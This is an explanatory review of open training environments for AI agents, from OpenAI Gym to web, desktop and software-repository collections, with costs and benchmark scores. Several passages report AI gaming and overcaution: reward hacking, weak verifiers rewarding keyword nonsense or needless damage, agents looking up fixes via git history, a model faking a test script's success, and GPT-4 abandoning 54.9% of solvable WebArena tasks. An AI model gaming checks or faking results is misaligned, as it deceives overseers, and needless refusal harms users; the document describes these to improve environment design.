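# Open environment libraries for training AI agents, and what they give developers with limited compute

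## What a training environment is: from OpenAI Gym to language-model agents

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. It reads the state of some software, acts on it, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of time. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which developers train partly by giving it tasks in environments. An environment consists of a task, the software the agent works in, the actions it can take, and a way of scoring the result. One environment might contain a code repository with a known bug to fix, and another might contain a mock online shop where the agent has to place an order. Researchers and companies have published such environments since 2016, and anyone can copy them for free.

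Computing power, unlike an open environment, can't be copied for free. If a lack of money or a legal cap limits how much of it a developer can use for training, what can that developer still build with free environments?

Training an agent takes a base model, environments, sandboxes and compute. The base model is a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Sandboxes are isolated containers or virtual machines where the agent's commands run, so a stray deletion harms nothing outside them. Developers use compute to run the model's attempts at the tasks and to update its parameters. Some base models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters and train them further, so these models can be shared as freely as environments. But each developer has to rent or buy their own sandboxes and compute.

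A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the FLOP a developer may use to train a model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model in public environments on 512 chips over two months, or roughly 740,000 GPU-hours if the chips were never idle.

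### The loop in OpenAI Gym

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that the total reward rises. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented the toolkit that gave this loop its standard form in code. The toolkit provided a single interface to a mixed collection of tasks (Atari games, simulated robots, the board game Go, and small exercises such as reversing a sequence).

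A program interacts with the environment mainly through two commands, `reset` and `step`. `reset` puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation, which is what the agent can see. `step` takes an action and returns a new observation, a reward, some diagnostic information and a flag called `done`, which is true when the episode has ended. The program calls `step` repeatedly until `done` is true, then calls `reset`.

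CartPole, one of the simplest Gym tasks, shows the whole cycle. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right. Each observation is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. At first it pushes more or less at random, and the pole falls within moments. Over many episodes, the algorithm makes the pushes that preceded high point totals more likely, and the pole stays up.

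Brockman and colleagues standardised the environment but not the agent. Any learning program that could call `reset` and `step` could therefore train on any task in the collection, and anyone could make a new task available to all of those programs by writing the two functions. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022), which describes a later toolkit, credits Gym with letting researchers compare algorithms across a wide range of environments without integration work. OpenEnv, a recent interface for language-model environments, uses the same two functions.

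Gym's designers also tried to keep scores comparable. Any change to a task's behaviour brought a new version number, so CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1, and OpenAI asked people who posted results on the public scoreboards to describe their method and link to their code. Brockman and colleagues warned that a user can raise the final score with arbitrary amounts of computation. The scoreboard then compares hardware budgets, so they asked people to look at how much practice an algorithm needed as well. When a model does well, the effect of extra compute can likewise be mistaken for the effect of good environments.

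Environments also need more upkeep than datasets, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement-learning software. An image classifier can be trained on almost any large set of labelled images, but an environment has to run on the user's operating system and with a current version of Python, match the interface of the learning code and be free of bugs. OpenAI put few resources into Gym after releasing it, and by late 2020 nobody maintained it. When OpenAI handed it to the volunteers who became the Farama Foundation, in early 2021, it often failed to install. Yet by October 2022 people had installed it more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used it.

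That month the foundation announced Gymnasium, a continuation of Gym that it would maintain itself. Users could switch to it by changing one line of code. Gym no longer receives updates. Developers can copy environments for free, but those who copy several hundred may also have to make small repairs to each one.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) also explains why the library splits the loop's `done` signal into termination, where the task really ends, and truncation, where a time limit cuts it off. A car might cross the finish line on course to crash a second later. If the race ends at the line, the crash never happens and the driving was fine. If the time limit stopped the car at that moment instead, the algorithm should count the likely crash against the driver. Language-model agents are often truncated because their developers cap the number of turns.

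### OpenAI Universe

Writing environments one at a time is slow, so in December 2016 OpenAI tried to make many at once from existing software. Its Universe platform ran a game or a web browser inside a container and gave the agent the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, without needing the program's source code. OpenAI released it with more than 1,000 environments, a few hundred of them with a reward signal. MIT Technology Review listed using online forms, email and spreadsheets among the skills that agents might learn there. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, announced the launch in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI and took the effort as a sign that AI's new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

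Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) introduced a replacement, Gym Retro, which returned to console games, and conceded that Universe had not produced good results. Universe's environments ran asynchronously, so the game kept going while the agent computed its next move. They also ran only in real time, whereas simulations can usually be run at many times normal speed. Software often had to infer the state of the game from the screen, and did so unreliably. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016) had already noted that the remote-desktop connection lowered the frame rate and lengthened training.

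Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on a Universe agent for operating web pages, later gave Patel a different explanation in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the project came far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random almost never reaches a reward, so it uses up compute and learns nothing. It first needs the knowledge in a language model, and today's computer-using agents are trained on top of one.

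Both accounts are probably right, but Karpathy's is more fundamental. Faster and more reliable containers would have made Universe cheaper to run, but an agent that never filled in a form correctly would still have had nothing to learn from. More than a thousand free environments were of little use to people who had no model good enough to put in them. For a small developer today, the open-weight base model matters at least as much as the environments.

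### When the agent is a language model

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes early reinforcement learning on language models as a single-step episode, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. In agentic training, an episode runs over many steps, the model sees only part of the world at any time, and its output includes actions that change that world as well as text.

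Gym's loop survives this change, though every part of it gets heavier.

| Part of the loop | CartPole | Bug-fixing with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| `reset` | Sets the pole near upright | Starts a fresh sandbox with the faulty repository |
| Observation | Four numbers | The bug report, then the output of each command |
| Action | A push left or right | A shell command or a file edit, written as text |
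| Reward | One point per step upright | 1 if the right tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 |
| End of episode | The pole falls or time runs out | The model submits its fix or reaches the turn limit |

A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, has to turn that text into actions. The harness gives the model the task and the history so far, finds the command in the model's output, runs it in the sandbox and adds the result to the history for the next turn. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, counts the harness as one of the five parts of an environment, along with the task description, the software that holds the state, the tools and the verifier. Keeping the harness separate is useful because developers can run the same repository and tests under different harnesses. Senghaas and colleagues adapted two harnesses for their bug-fixing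 tasks, in which the model can run shell commands and edit files for at most 200 turns. After the model submits, the repository's own test suite runs, and the reward depends on whether the tests that the bug had broken now pass.

The verifier is the code or model that makes this last decision. Jiaxin Zhang prefers verifiers that execute something, such as a test suite or a comparison of a database with its expected final state, because a second language model acting as judge, though easier to set up, is also easier to fool. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Verifiers can also fail correct work. In the mathematics environment for INTELLECT-3, the rule-based checker rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, and Prime Intellect had a small judge model recheck everything marked wrong.

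Sandboxes have no real counterpart in CartPole, which any laptop can simulate quickly. During training on programming problems, Senghaas and colleagues kept more than 4,000 sandboxes running at once. With thousands open, the standard software for managing containers delayed each command by as much as 2.5 seconds, so the company built its own system to bypass it. A developer who downloads an environment but has no such system will train much more slowly.

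### Eight attempts at one bug

Developers can learn little from the model's score on a single attempt, because a pass might mean that the model did something clever or that the bug was trivial. They usually let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

For example, a language model might attempt one bug-fixing task in eight rollouts, all from the same starting state. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. If three pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, and five fail and receive 0, the group average is 3/8, or 0.375. The trainer subtracts this average from each reward, which gives each passing rollout a signal of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. It then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing rollouts more probable, with weight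 0.625, and those in the failing rollouts less probable, with weight 0.375.

Every token in a rollout gets the same signal. If an agent ran ten commands in the wrong file before it found the bug and passed, those ten commands become more probable too. Training compensates for this only by averaging over many tasks and attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The common alternative at the time trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model would do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. However, it requires more attempts per task, and DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question.

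The original form of GRPO also divides each signal by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.484, so the signals become about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this step as a bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.3% on one level of a mathematics test with the division and 54.1% under REINFORCE, an older, simpler method. Senghaas and colleagues used the difference from the average without dividing it.

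The dispute does not affect groups in which every rollout gets the same result. If all eight attempts pass, the average is 1 and every signal is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, every signal is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the parameters do not change, even though the developer has run eight full rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens. When the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts get the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, 44% of groups of eight give no signal.

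More attempts at a task give a stronger training signal but use more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts give 95% of the signal that a very large group would give on a task the model solves half the time, whereas a task with a 5% success rate needs 69. A weak base model fails most of the hard tasks most of the time, so even when the environments are free, its developer pays for several times as many rollouts to learn the same amount from each task.

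Developers respond by choosing tasks more carefully. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ran 16 rollouts per task, sorted tasks by how often the model solved them and stopped sampling those it always solved. Jiaxin Zhang recommends tasks that the current model gets right about half the time, where the variance p(1 − p) is highest, and advises measuring again during training because tasks become easier as the model improves. Finer scoring can also make some groups of rollouts useful, because two failed attempts may get different scores if the verifier reports the share of tests that pass. A public collection's value to a particular developer depends much more on how many of its tasks that developer's model solves sometimes than on its total size.

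### Learning from recordings

When eight rollouts all pass, GRPO can't learn from them because they earn the same reward, but a different model can learn from the eight working solutions. The record of an attempt, including the task, each command, each result and the final fix, is called a trajectory. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate trajectories. It reads one up to some point, and the trainer makes the recorded next step more probable. This training doesn't need a sandbox or a verifier. Someone has to pay for the rollouts only once, and the resulting file is as easy to copy as an environment.

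Imitation and reinforcement learning both change the probability of the tokens in an attempt, and *DeepSeekMath* describes both with one formula. Imitation gives every recorded token a weight of 1, whoever produced it. GRPO samples attempts from the current model and weights them by relative reward, so the steps that led to a failure become less likely. Fresh attempts helped even without the negative weights. DeepSeek trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers in two ways, once with answers sampled before training began and once with answers sampled during training. The two did about equally well early on, but later the fresh answers gave clearly better results. By then the model had changed so much that its old answers were a poor guide to its current behavior.

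In practice most developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning, starting with imitation. Senghaas and colleagues gave their base model two rounds of imitation training, the second on tool use and long tasks, before any reinforcement learning. Imitation comes first because a model that cannot yet write a well-formed command fails all eight attempts in a group and gets no signal, as happened with Karpathy's web agent. Jiaxin Zhang cites Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks automatically, where reinforcement learning barely improved a small model that had skipped the imitation stage. Too much imitation also does harm, because a model that always makes the same attempt produces groups with no differences to compare.

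A developer with very little compute could stop after imitation and never run a sandbox during training. Training would then be limited by the model that made the recordings, because there are no successful trajectories to copy for tasks that were too hard for it.

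## Shared web and desktop environments: World of Bits, WebArena and OSWorld

Unlike CartPole, a website can change between attempts and gives no signal of whether an agent has completed its task. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) offered an early answer to both problems. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and answered them on real websites with a keyboard and mouse. The platform saved the web traffic so that an agent could later click and type in an offline copy of the same pages.

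The work also led to MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages, each with one short exercise such as filling in a form or clicking the right button. A program can generate endless variants of each page and check directly in the page's code whether the agent succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) added longer and more varied exercises, and the enlarged set became known as MiniWoB++. The paper describes the problem Karpathy later recalled from Universe, which arises in tasks like booking a flight because one mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

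Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an artificial shop and filled it with real goods, 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping requests. The agent sees a simplified text version of each page and can do two things, type a search or choose a button. The episode ends when it buys something, and a formula then scores the purchase:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

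One customer wants black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather, with puffy soles, for under $90. The request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys waterproof sneakers in the right color for $80, but with hard soles, earns 3/4. Because of this partial credit, even a group of failed attempts can carry a training signal.

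Yao and colleagues trained their agents in the simulated shop, first on examples from human shoppers and then with reinforcement learning. They also tested the agents on the real Amazon and eBay, where the agents did about as well as in the simulation. Skills learned on an artificial site can therefore carry over to real ones, at least for a task as regular as shopping.

### A forum post in WebArena

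Saved traffic is limited to the pages somebody visited during the recording. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses working websites instead. It runs open-source software for a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, loaded with data from real sites. The forum alone has 127,390 posts. Each site comes as a Docker image, which packages the program with its database, so anyone can run an identical copy. To undo an agent's changes, the developer deletes the running copy and starts a new one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

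In one of WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent has to ask on a forum whether one needs a car in New York. A saved cookie has already logged it in. It can see the page as a screenshot, as code, or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline that screen readers also use. Every element in the outline has a number, so the agent can write `click [1582]` to press a button. To complete the task, it has to find the New York forum, open the form for a new post, type the question, submit it and stop.

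The verifier then finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", meaning it is in the right forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to get there. The second check is crude, though. "Do I need a car if I live in NYC?" is a good post and would fail, while a line of nonsense containing the four words would pass. Such errors make a test score slightly inaccurate, but in training they could reward the model thousands of times for including the four words, whether or not the post makes sense.

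Some WebArena tasks ask for a written answer. For those where the wording could vary most, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answer with a reference, and its judgments matched their own in 39 of 40 cases. They also included impossible tasks to test whether agents would say that the tasks couldn't be done. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task looked impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. Removing that instruction raised its total score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

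By then every new web benchmark came with its own code. *WorkArena* (2024) introduced a set of office tasks along with BrowserGym, which gave web benchmarks a shared interface based on Gym's. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended BrowserGym to six families of benchmarks, including MiniWoB and WebArena. To add a task, a developer writes two functions: `setup`, which brings the browser to the starting page and returns the goal, and `validate`, which runs after every action and returns a reward. An agent written for one of the benchmarks runs on the others without changes.

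### Amazon's cookies in OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the environment from the browser to the whole computer. The agent controls a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The machine usually runs the Linux system Ubuntu with a browser, an office suite, an email program and an image editor. The agent sees the screen, optionally with an accessibility tree, and controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short commands such as `click(300, 540)`.

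In one task, a user asks for help getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved. A configuration file describes the whole task, including which snapshot, or saved state of the machine, to start from. The environment restores that snapshot, then runs setup commands that open programs or download files. The agent has to work out that the user means cookies. It might open Chrome's settings, search the stored site data for Amazon, delete what it finds and write `DONE`. The environment then copies the browser's cookie data out of the virtual machine, and a function checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

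An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of everything, would also pass. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their checks generally test for the requested result and do little to detect needless damage along the way. They found no efficient way to detect such damage.

Other developers could adapt OSWorld's infrastructure, as *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) did for Windows, but licensing limits how widely such adaptations can spread. Xie and colleagues' 43 Windows tasks need an activated copy of Windows, and they left out macOS because its terms forbid running it on other companies' hardware. Most free public desktop tasks are therefore Linux tasks.

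*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) did the same for phones. The agent taps, swipes and types on a simulated Pixel 6, whose clock always starts at the same minute in October 2023. Each of the 116 tasks is a template. For example, "Send a text message to {number} with message: {message}" gets a new number and message on every run, and the verifier checks the phone's message database for exactly those values. The templates can produce millions of different tasks, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing the answers.

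The best scores in the original papers are now history, but they show where the field started.

| Environment | Tasks | Success check | Best agent at release | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (2022) | 12,087 requests | Compares the purchase with the request | 28.7% | 59.6% |
| WebArena (2023) | 812 | Compares the answer, or inspects the site | 14.41% | 78.24% |
| OSWorld (2024) | 369 | 134 functions that inspect files, settings and program data | 12.24% | 72.36% |
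| AndroidWorld (2024) | 116 templates | Inspects the phone's stored data | 30.6% | 80.0% |

### From tests to training

WebShop's best agent was trained in WebShop. The other three scores in the table come from general-purpose models that received instructions but no training in the environments, because those environments were published mainly as tests.

Training in these environments would have been hard at the time. The best model that worked from OSWorld screenshots alone succeeded in under 6% of cases, so most groups of eight rollouts would have contained no success. There were also too few tasks, because they took so long to make. Nine computer-science students spent about 1,800 hours creating OSWorld's 369 tasks, or almost five hours per task. Anyone who trains a model on those tasks can no longer use them to test it.

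Still, a good test already has most of what reinforcement learning needs: a fixed starting state, a reset and an automatic score. The designers knew that their benchmarks could be used this way. Xie and colleagues supplied a reduced set of 13 action types for reinforcement learning, Rawles and colleagues pointed out that randomised task templates suit it, and BrowserGym proposes a split between training and test tasks for each benchmark. Once models could sometimes succeed, developers still needed more tasks.

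Researchers still use WebShop's existing supply of shopping tasks. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) had two small open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, attempt 1,920 shopping tasks in a shop cut down to 1,000 products. The researchers kept only attempts with a perfect score as training material, 497 from the smaller model and 567 from the larger, and held back another 500 tasks for testing. Roughly one usable recording for every four tasks is a decent yield, given that no human demonstrator or large model had to solve the tasks.

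### Orchard

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking open result for browser agents. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate a browser from screenshots. The model first learned to imitate about 400 recordings from a 235-billion-parameter model, and was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 open-ended tasks.

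The trained model succeeded on 74.1% of the tasks in WebVoyager, 67.0% in Online-Mind2Web and 64.0% in DeepShop, three tests of web browsing. Its average of 68.4% was the best for any open model and close to the results of products from OpenAI and Google. The model also clearly beat the larger one that had made its recordings. Peng and colleagues credit this to its practice in the environment, which is the most likely explanation, although it also specialized in web browsing while the larger model was a generalist.

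These numbers are encouraging for a developer with limited compute, but WebVoyager sends agents to live websites and has a language model judge the outcome, which is less reliable than checking a cookie file. Its scores also can't be compared with OSWorld's, because browsing the web is a much narrower skill than operating a computer.

Peng and colleagues also used Orchard's infrastructure to train an assistant for email, calendars and similar chores on only about 200 synthetic tasks. Given three tries per task, the assistant succeeded at least once on 59.6% of tasks and all three times on 31.7%. When they put the same model into a better harness, without further training, these figures rose to 73.9% and 41.0%. Evidently, ordinary programming can fix some failures that seem to come from too little training.

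### Changing websites and faulty checks

For each OSWorld task, two people who hadn't written it tried it out, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, still had to work through more than 300 issues later. Websites had changed since the tasks were written, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring checks gave wrong results. The lab released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

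WebArena also has a cleaned-up version, WebArena-Lite, with 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) reports results on this version and justifies the choice by saying that many of the original tasks are impossible and that humans completed only 78%. The 22% human failure rate is weak evidence of broken tasks, because Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the failures to people misreading the request, answering incompletely or leaving the job unfinished.

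Random templates can also produce faulty tasks. AndroidWorld prepares the phone for each task, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that no automatic process confirms in advance that every random combination is possible, coherent and not already solved at the start. In training, a task that is impossible or already solved wastes a full group of rollouts, since every attempt gets the same reward. A task whose check accepts the wrong result is the worst case, because some rollouts will pass the check that way by accident and training will then make that behavior more likely.

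Developers who download these environments should therefore expect to test the tasks before training on them. Self-hosted and offline tasks stay fixed once repaired, but tasks on live sites can break again when the sites change.

### Scores in 2026

The best models have since passed the human score on OSWorld. According to *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, the company Yutori's copy of the official table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026 and Claude Opus 5 reached 83.4%, both working from the screen alone. The top entry, a more elaborate agent system, scored 90.2%. The human score of 72.36% comes from students who were new to the software and worked on the tasks before they were repaired, so it understates what a skilled office worker could do.

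XLANG Lab released a harder successor in June 2026. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, each scored at many weighted checkpoints. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks that work without internet access. These scores give partial credit for the checkpoints an agent passes. Epoch AI prefers a stricter measure that gives credit only for tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint.

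### What a screen costs

Web and desktop environments take more compute to run than a text terminal, where an observation is often a few lines of output. Xie and colleagues found that the raw accessibility tree of a desktop can reach millions of tokens, and that even a filtered tree is long. Web pages are smaller, but Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues found trees of more than 100,000 tokens, when projects that trained open models could often fit only 8,000. Screenshots avoid the long text, but the model must process a new image at nearly every step and learn exactly where to click.

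Virtual machines also use more resources than containers because each runs its own operating system, whereas containers share one. OSWorld does not store a separate snapshot for each task because each would take up gigabytes. AndroidWorld is the exception, needing only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, which a laptop can spare.

WebArena's bottleneck is that its tasks share the same websites, so one agent may delete the reviews that another is counting. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could run only two to four of its tasks at once, compared with up to 20 on a single laptop for benchmarks without this problem. Running hundreds of rollouts at a time therefore requires many copies of every site. XLANG Lab similarly spread OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines over Amazon's cloud, and a complete evaluation takes under an hour, according to the project's website, *OSWorld*.

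Renting sandboxes is still affordable. Peng and colleagues estimated the price of running 128 sandboxes for ten days, each with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Two commercial services would each charge $7,078. Running Orchard's software on rented cloud machines would cost $3,362, or $673 on spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at any moment. These prices work out to between 2 and 23 cents per sandbox-hour.

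GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task. A group of eight rollouts of that length would use 5.3 sandbox-hours, which would cost between 12 cents and $1.23 at these prices, and probably somewhat more with full virtual machines. The chips that run the model are likely to cost more than the sandboxes, because their hourly price is far higher and they sit idle while pages load.

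## Software repositories as environments: SWE-bench to OpenSWE

Coding tasks take much less work to collect than hand-written desktop tasks like OSWorld's, because programmers who work in public have already written down the problem, a solution and often a way to check it. Many of them use GitHub, where each project has a repository that holds its files and their change history. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a fix as a pull request, ideally with tests, which are short programs that check whether the project behaves as it should. If the maintainers approve the pull request, they merge it into the project.

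### One merged fix

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked out how to turn merged fixes into tasks. They give the model the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. They separate the pull request's tests from its other changes, which become the reference solution. Then they install the project and its dependencies in an isolated environment (now usually a Docker container) and run the tests with and without the reference solution. At least one test has to fail without it and pass with it. Tests that pass in both runs are also used for grading, so that a model can't succeed by fixing one thing and breaking another.

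One task comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function can make several charts share an axis. A user reported that `sharey=1` caused an error, although Python usually treats 1 as True. The old code accepted True and False but not 1 and 0. The maintainers' fix treats any value that isn't text as either true or false. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, kept the old check and added 1 and 0 to the accepted values.

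On the old code, one test, `test_shared`, fails and the other 39 pass. All 40 pass with Claude 2's patch, so Claude 2 solved the task even though its code differs from the maintainers'. A patch that made `sharey=1` work but broke one of the other 39 tests would have scored zero.

Most pull requests can't be used this way. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests, and 2,294 of those remained after installation and test runs. The team also dropped tasks whose tests called a function introduced only by the fix, since a model was unlikely to guess its name. Claude 2 had the best score at the time, 1.96%, but it received a selection of files and had to write the whole patch in one attempt rather than work as an agent.

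OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. They wanted to address overly specific tests, vague descriptions and difficult installations, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). SWE-bench Verified became the standard test for models trained on repository tasks, and all scores below are on this subset.

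### From a test to training sets

Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes for training, but without working environments. A model could learn to imitate the fixes, but it couldn't run the code or test its own patches.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first training set of real GitHub tasks with working environments. The team collected 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, but installing old software was so laborious that they focused on 11 projects and ended up with 2,438 tasks. This took about 200 hours of their time, or five minutes per task. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its score from 7.0% to 20.6%. They had so few trajectories because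 their sampling budget ran out before they ran out of tasks.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks without relying on people to write issues and tests. It starts from individual commits, generates tests where there are none, and has a language model write the issue from the failing tests. This gave 8,135 tasks, 4,578 of them from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench. The synthetic issues were good enough for training. A model trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic issues scored 27.8%, compared with 28.0% when trained on 400 from real issues.

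*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) reverses the procedure. It installs a working project once and then breaks it in hundreds of ways. A language model rewrites a function badly or undoes an old pull request, or a simple program deletes a condition or swaps an operator. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it makes a previously passing test fail. The method produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or under three cents per task, and took about 20 hours of labor. That cost includes written issues for only 10,000 of the bugs, but writing the rest would add about $1,000. Because tasks from the same project share a container, the whole set takes up 295 GB, compared with 6 TB for SWE-Gym.

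In 2026, agents took over the installation work. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests in 20 programming languages. An agent worked out how to install each project, and the team reused its instructions for every task from that project. Three language models judged whether each issue was clear enough. About one pull request in 920 passed, leaving 32,079 tasks. The agent's model calls cost about $1,900, but building the containers also took 26,400 job-hours, and storing them takes 26 TiB.

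Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, used three agents to build Scale-SWE: one to install the project, one to write tests and one to write the description. They report 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests, although the public release contains only about 20,200. A repository's stored history can include later changes, so an agent could look up the real fix with a command such as `git log --all`. To prevent this, their setup script deletes all history after the starting point.

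| Collection | Projects | Tasks | Model trained on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 11 | 2,438 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym subset (2025) | 10 | 4,578 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith (2025) | 128 | 50,137 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 40.2% |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 3,617 | 32,079 | None | – |
| Scale-SWE (2026) | 5,200 | 100,000 | Qwen3 30B | 64.0% |

All of these scores come from models trained to imitate a stronger model's successful trajectories, without reinforcement learning. The models being imitated improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so better environments account for only part of the gains in the last column.

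### How OpenSWE's agents build an environment

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu et al., March 2026) describes OpenSWE, the most fully documented of these projects. The researchers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two partner institutes, wanted to release the system that builds the environments as well as the tasks, because companies with large collections, such as the makers of SWE-Universe, had kept theirs private. They ran 572,114 Python pull requests through the system and got 45,320 working environments from 12,800 repositories.

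Four agents, all running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, handle each pull request:

- The exploration agent reads the project's instructions and lists of dependencies, and reports which versions and commands the others need.
- The Dockerfile agent writes the recipe for building the container.
- The evaluation agent picks the tests that bear on the issue, writes new ones where the pull request left gaps, and puts them in a script that reports success or failure.
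- The analysis agent reads the logs and sends each error back to the agent that can fix it. It gives up on hopeless cases, such as a project whose dependencies contradict each other.

The system then runs the script twice. The script must report failure with only the tests added, and success with the real fix added as well. Both runs are necessary because the first catches scripts that report success regardless of the code, and the second catches problems, such as a missing package, that make the tests fail regardless of the code. The language model writing the script can also fake the result, for example by printing a fixed success code without running any tests, so the analysis agent checks for this too.

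Much of the remaining work was ordinary engineering. In a pilot, downloads kept timing out during container builds, so the team prepared base containers for every common Python version and kept local copies of the repositories. They also stopped rebuilding a container when only the script had changed, which made those rounds five times faster. The build took about two weeks on 64 rented machines.

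### Tasks that pass validation and are still faulty

The two runs show that the unmodified code fails the tests and the merged fix passes them, but can't show that the tests check for the behavior described in the issue.

Fu and colleagues describe an issue that asks the program to check the full hash of a commit, a long code that identifies one change, while the tests accept only the first seven characters. They class the task as unsolvable because the issue and the tests conflict, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. In another example, the issue names both the file and the text to change, so the agent only has to copy the answer. Neither task is likely to give reinforcement learning a useful signal, and imitating a solution to the second would teach a model very little about finding bugs.

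Badertdinov and colleagues found further problems when they ran seven models on 300 of their tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the issue. Some issues depended on a web page that the agent couldn't open. Sometimes a model fixed the reported bug but broke something unrelated, although that may be a fair failure. The researchers then had a language model label every task with its likely faults. In a small matched sample, GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts but only 6% of the flagged ones. The labels therefore seem to work, and later users can use them for free.

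Badertdinov and colleagues also offer more than 120,000 extra tasks, with descriptions that a model wrote from the pull request. In a check of 509 descriptions made the same way, 23% revealed some detail of the solution. The extra tasks make the collection almost five times as large, but Badertdinov and colleagues treat them as less reliable.

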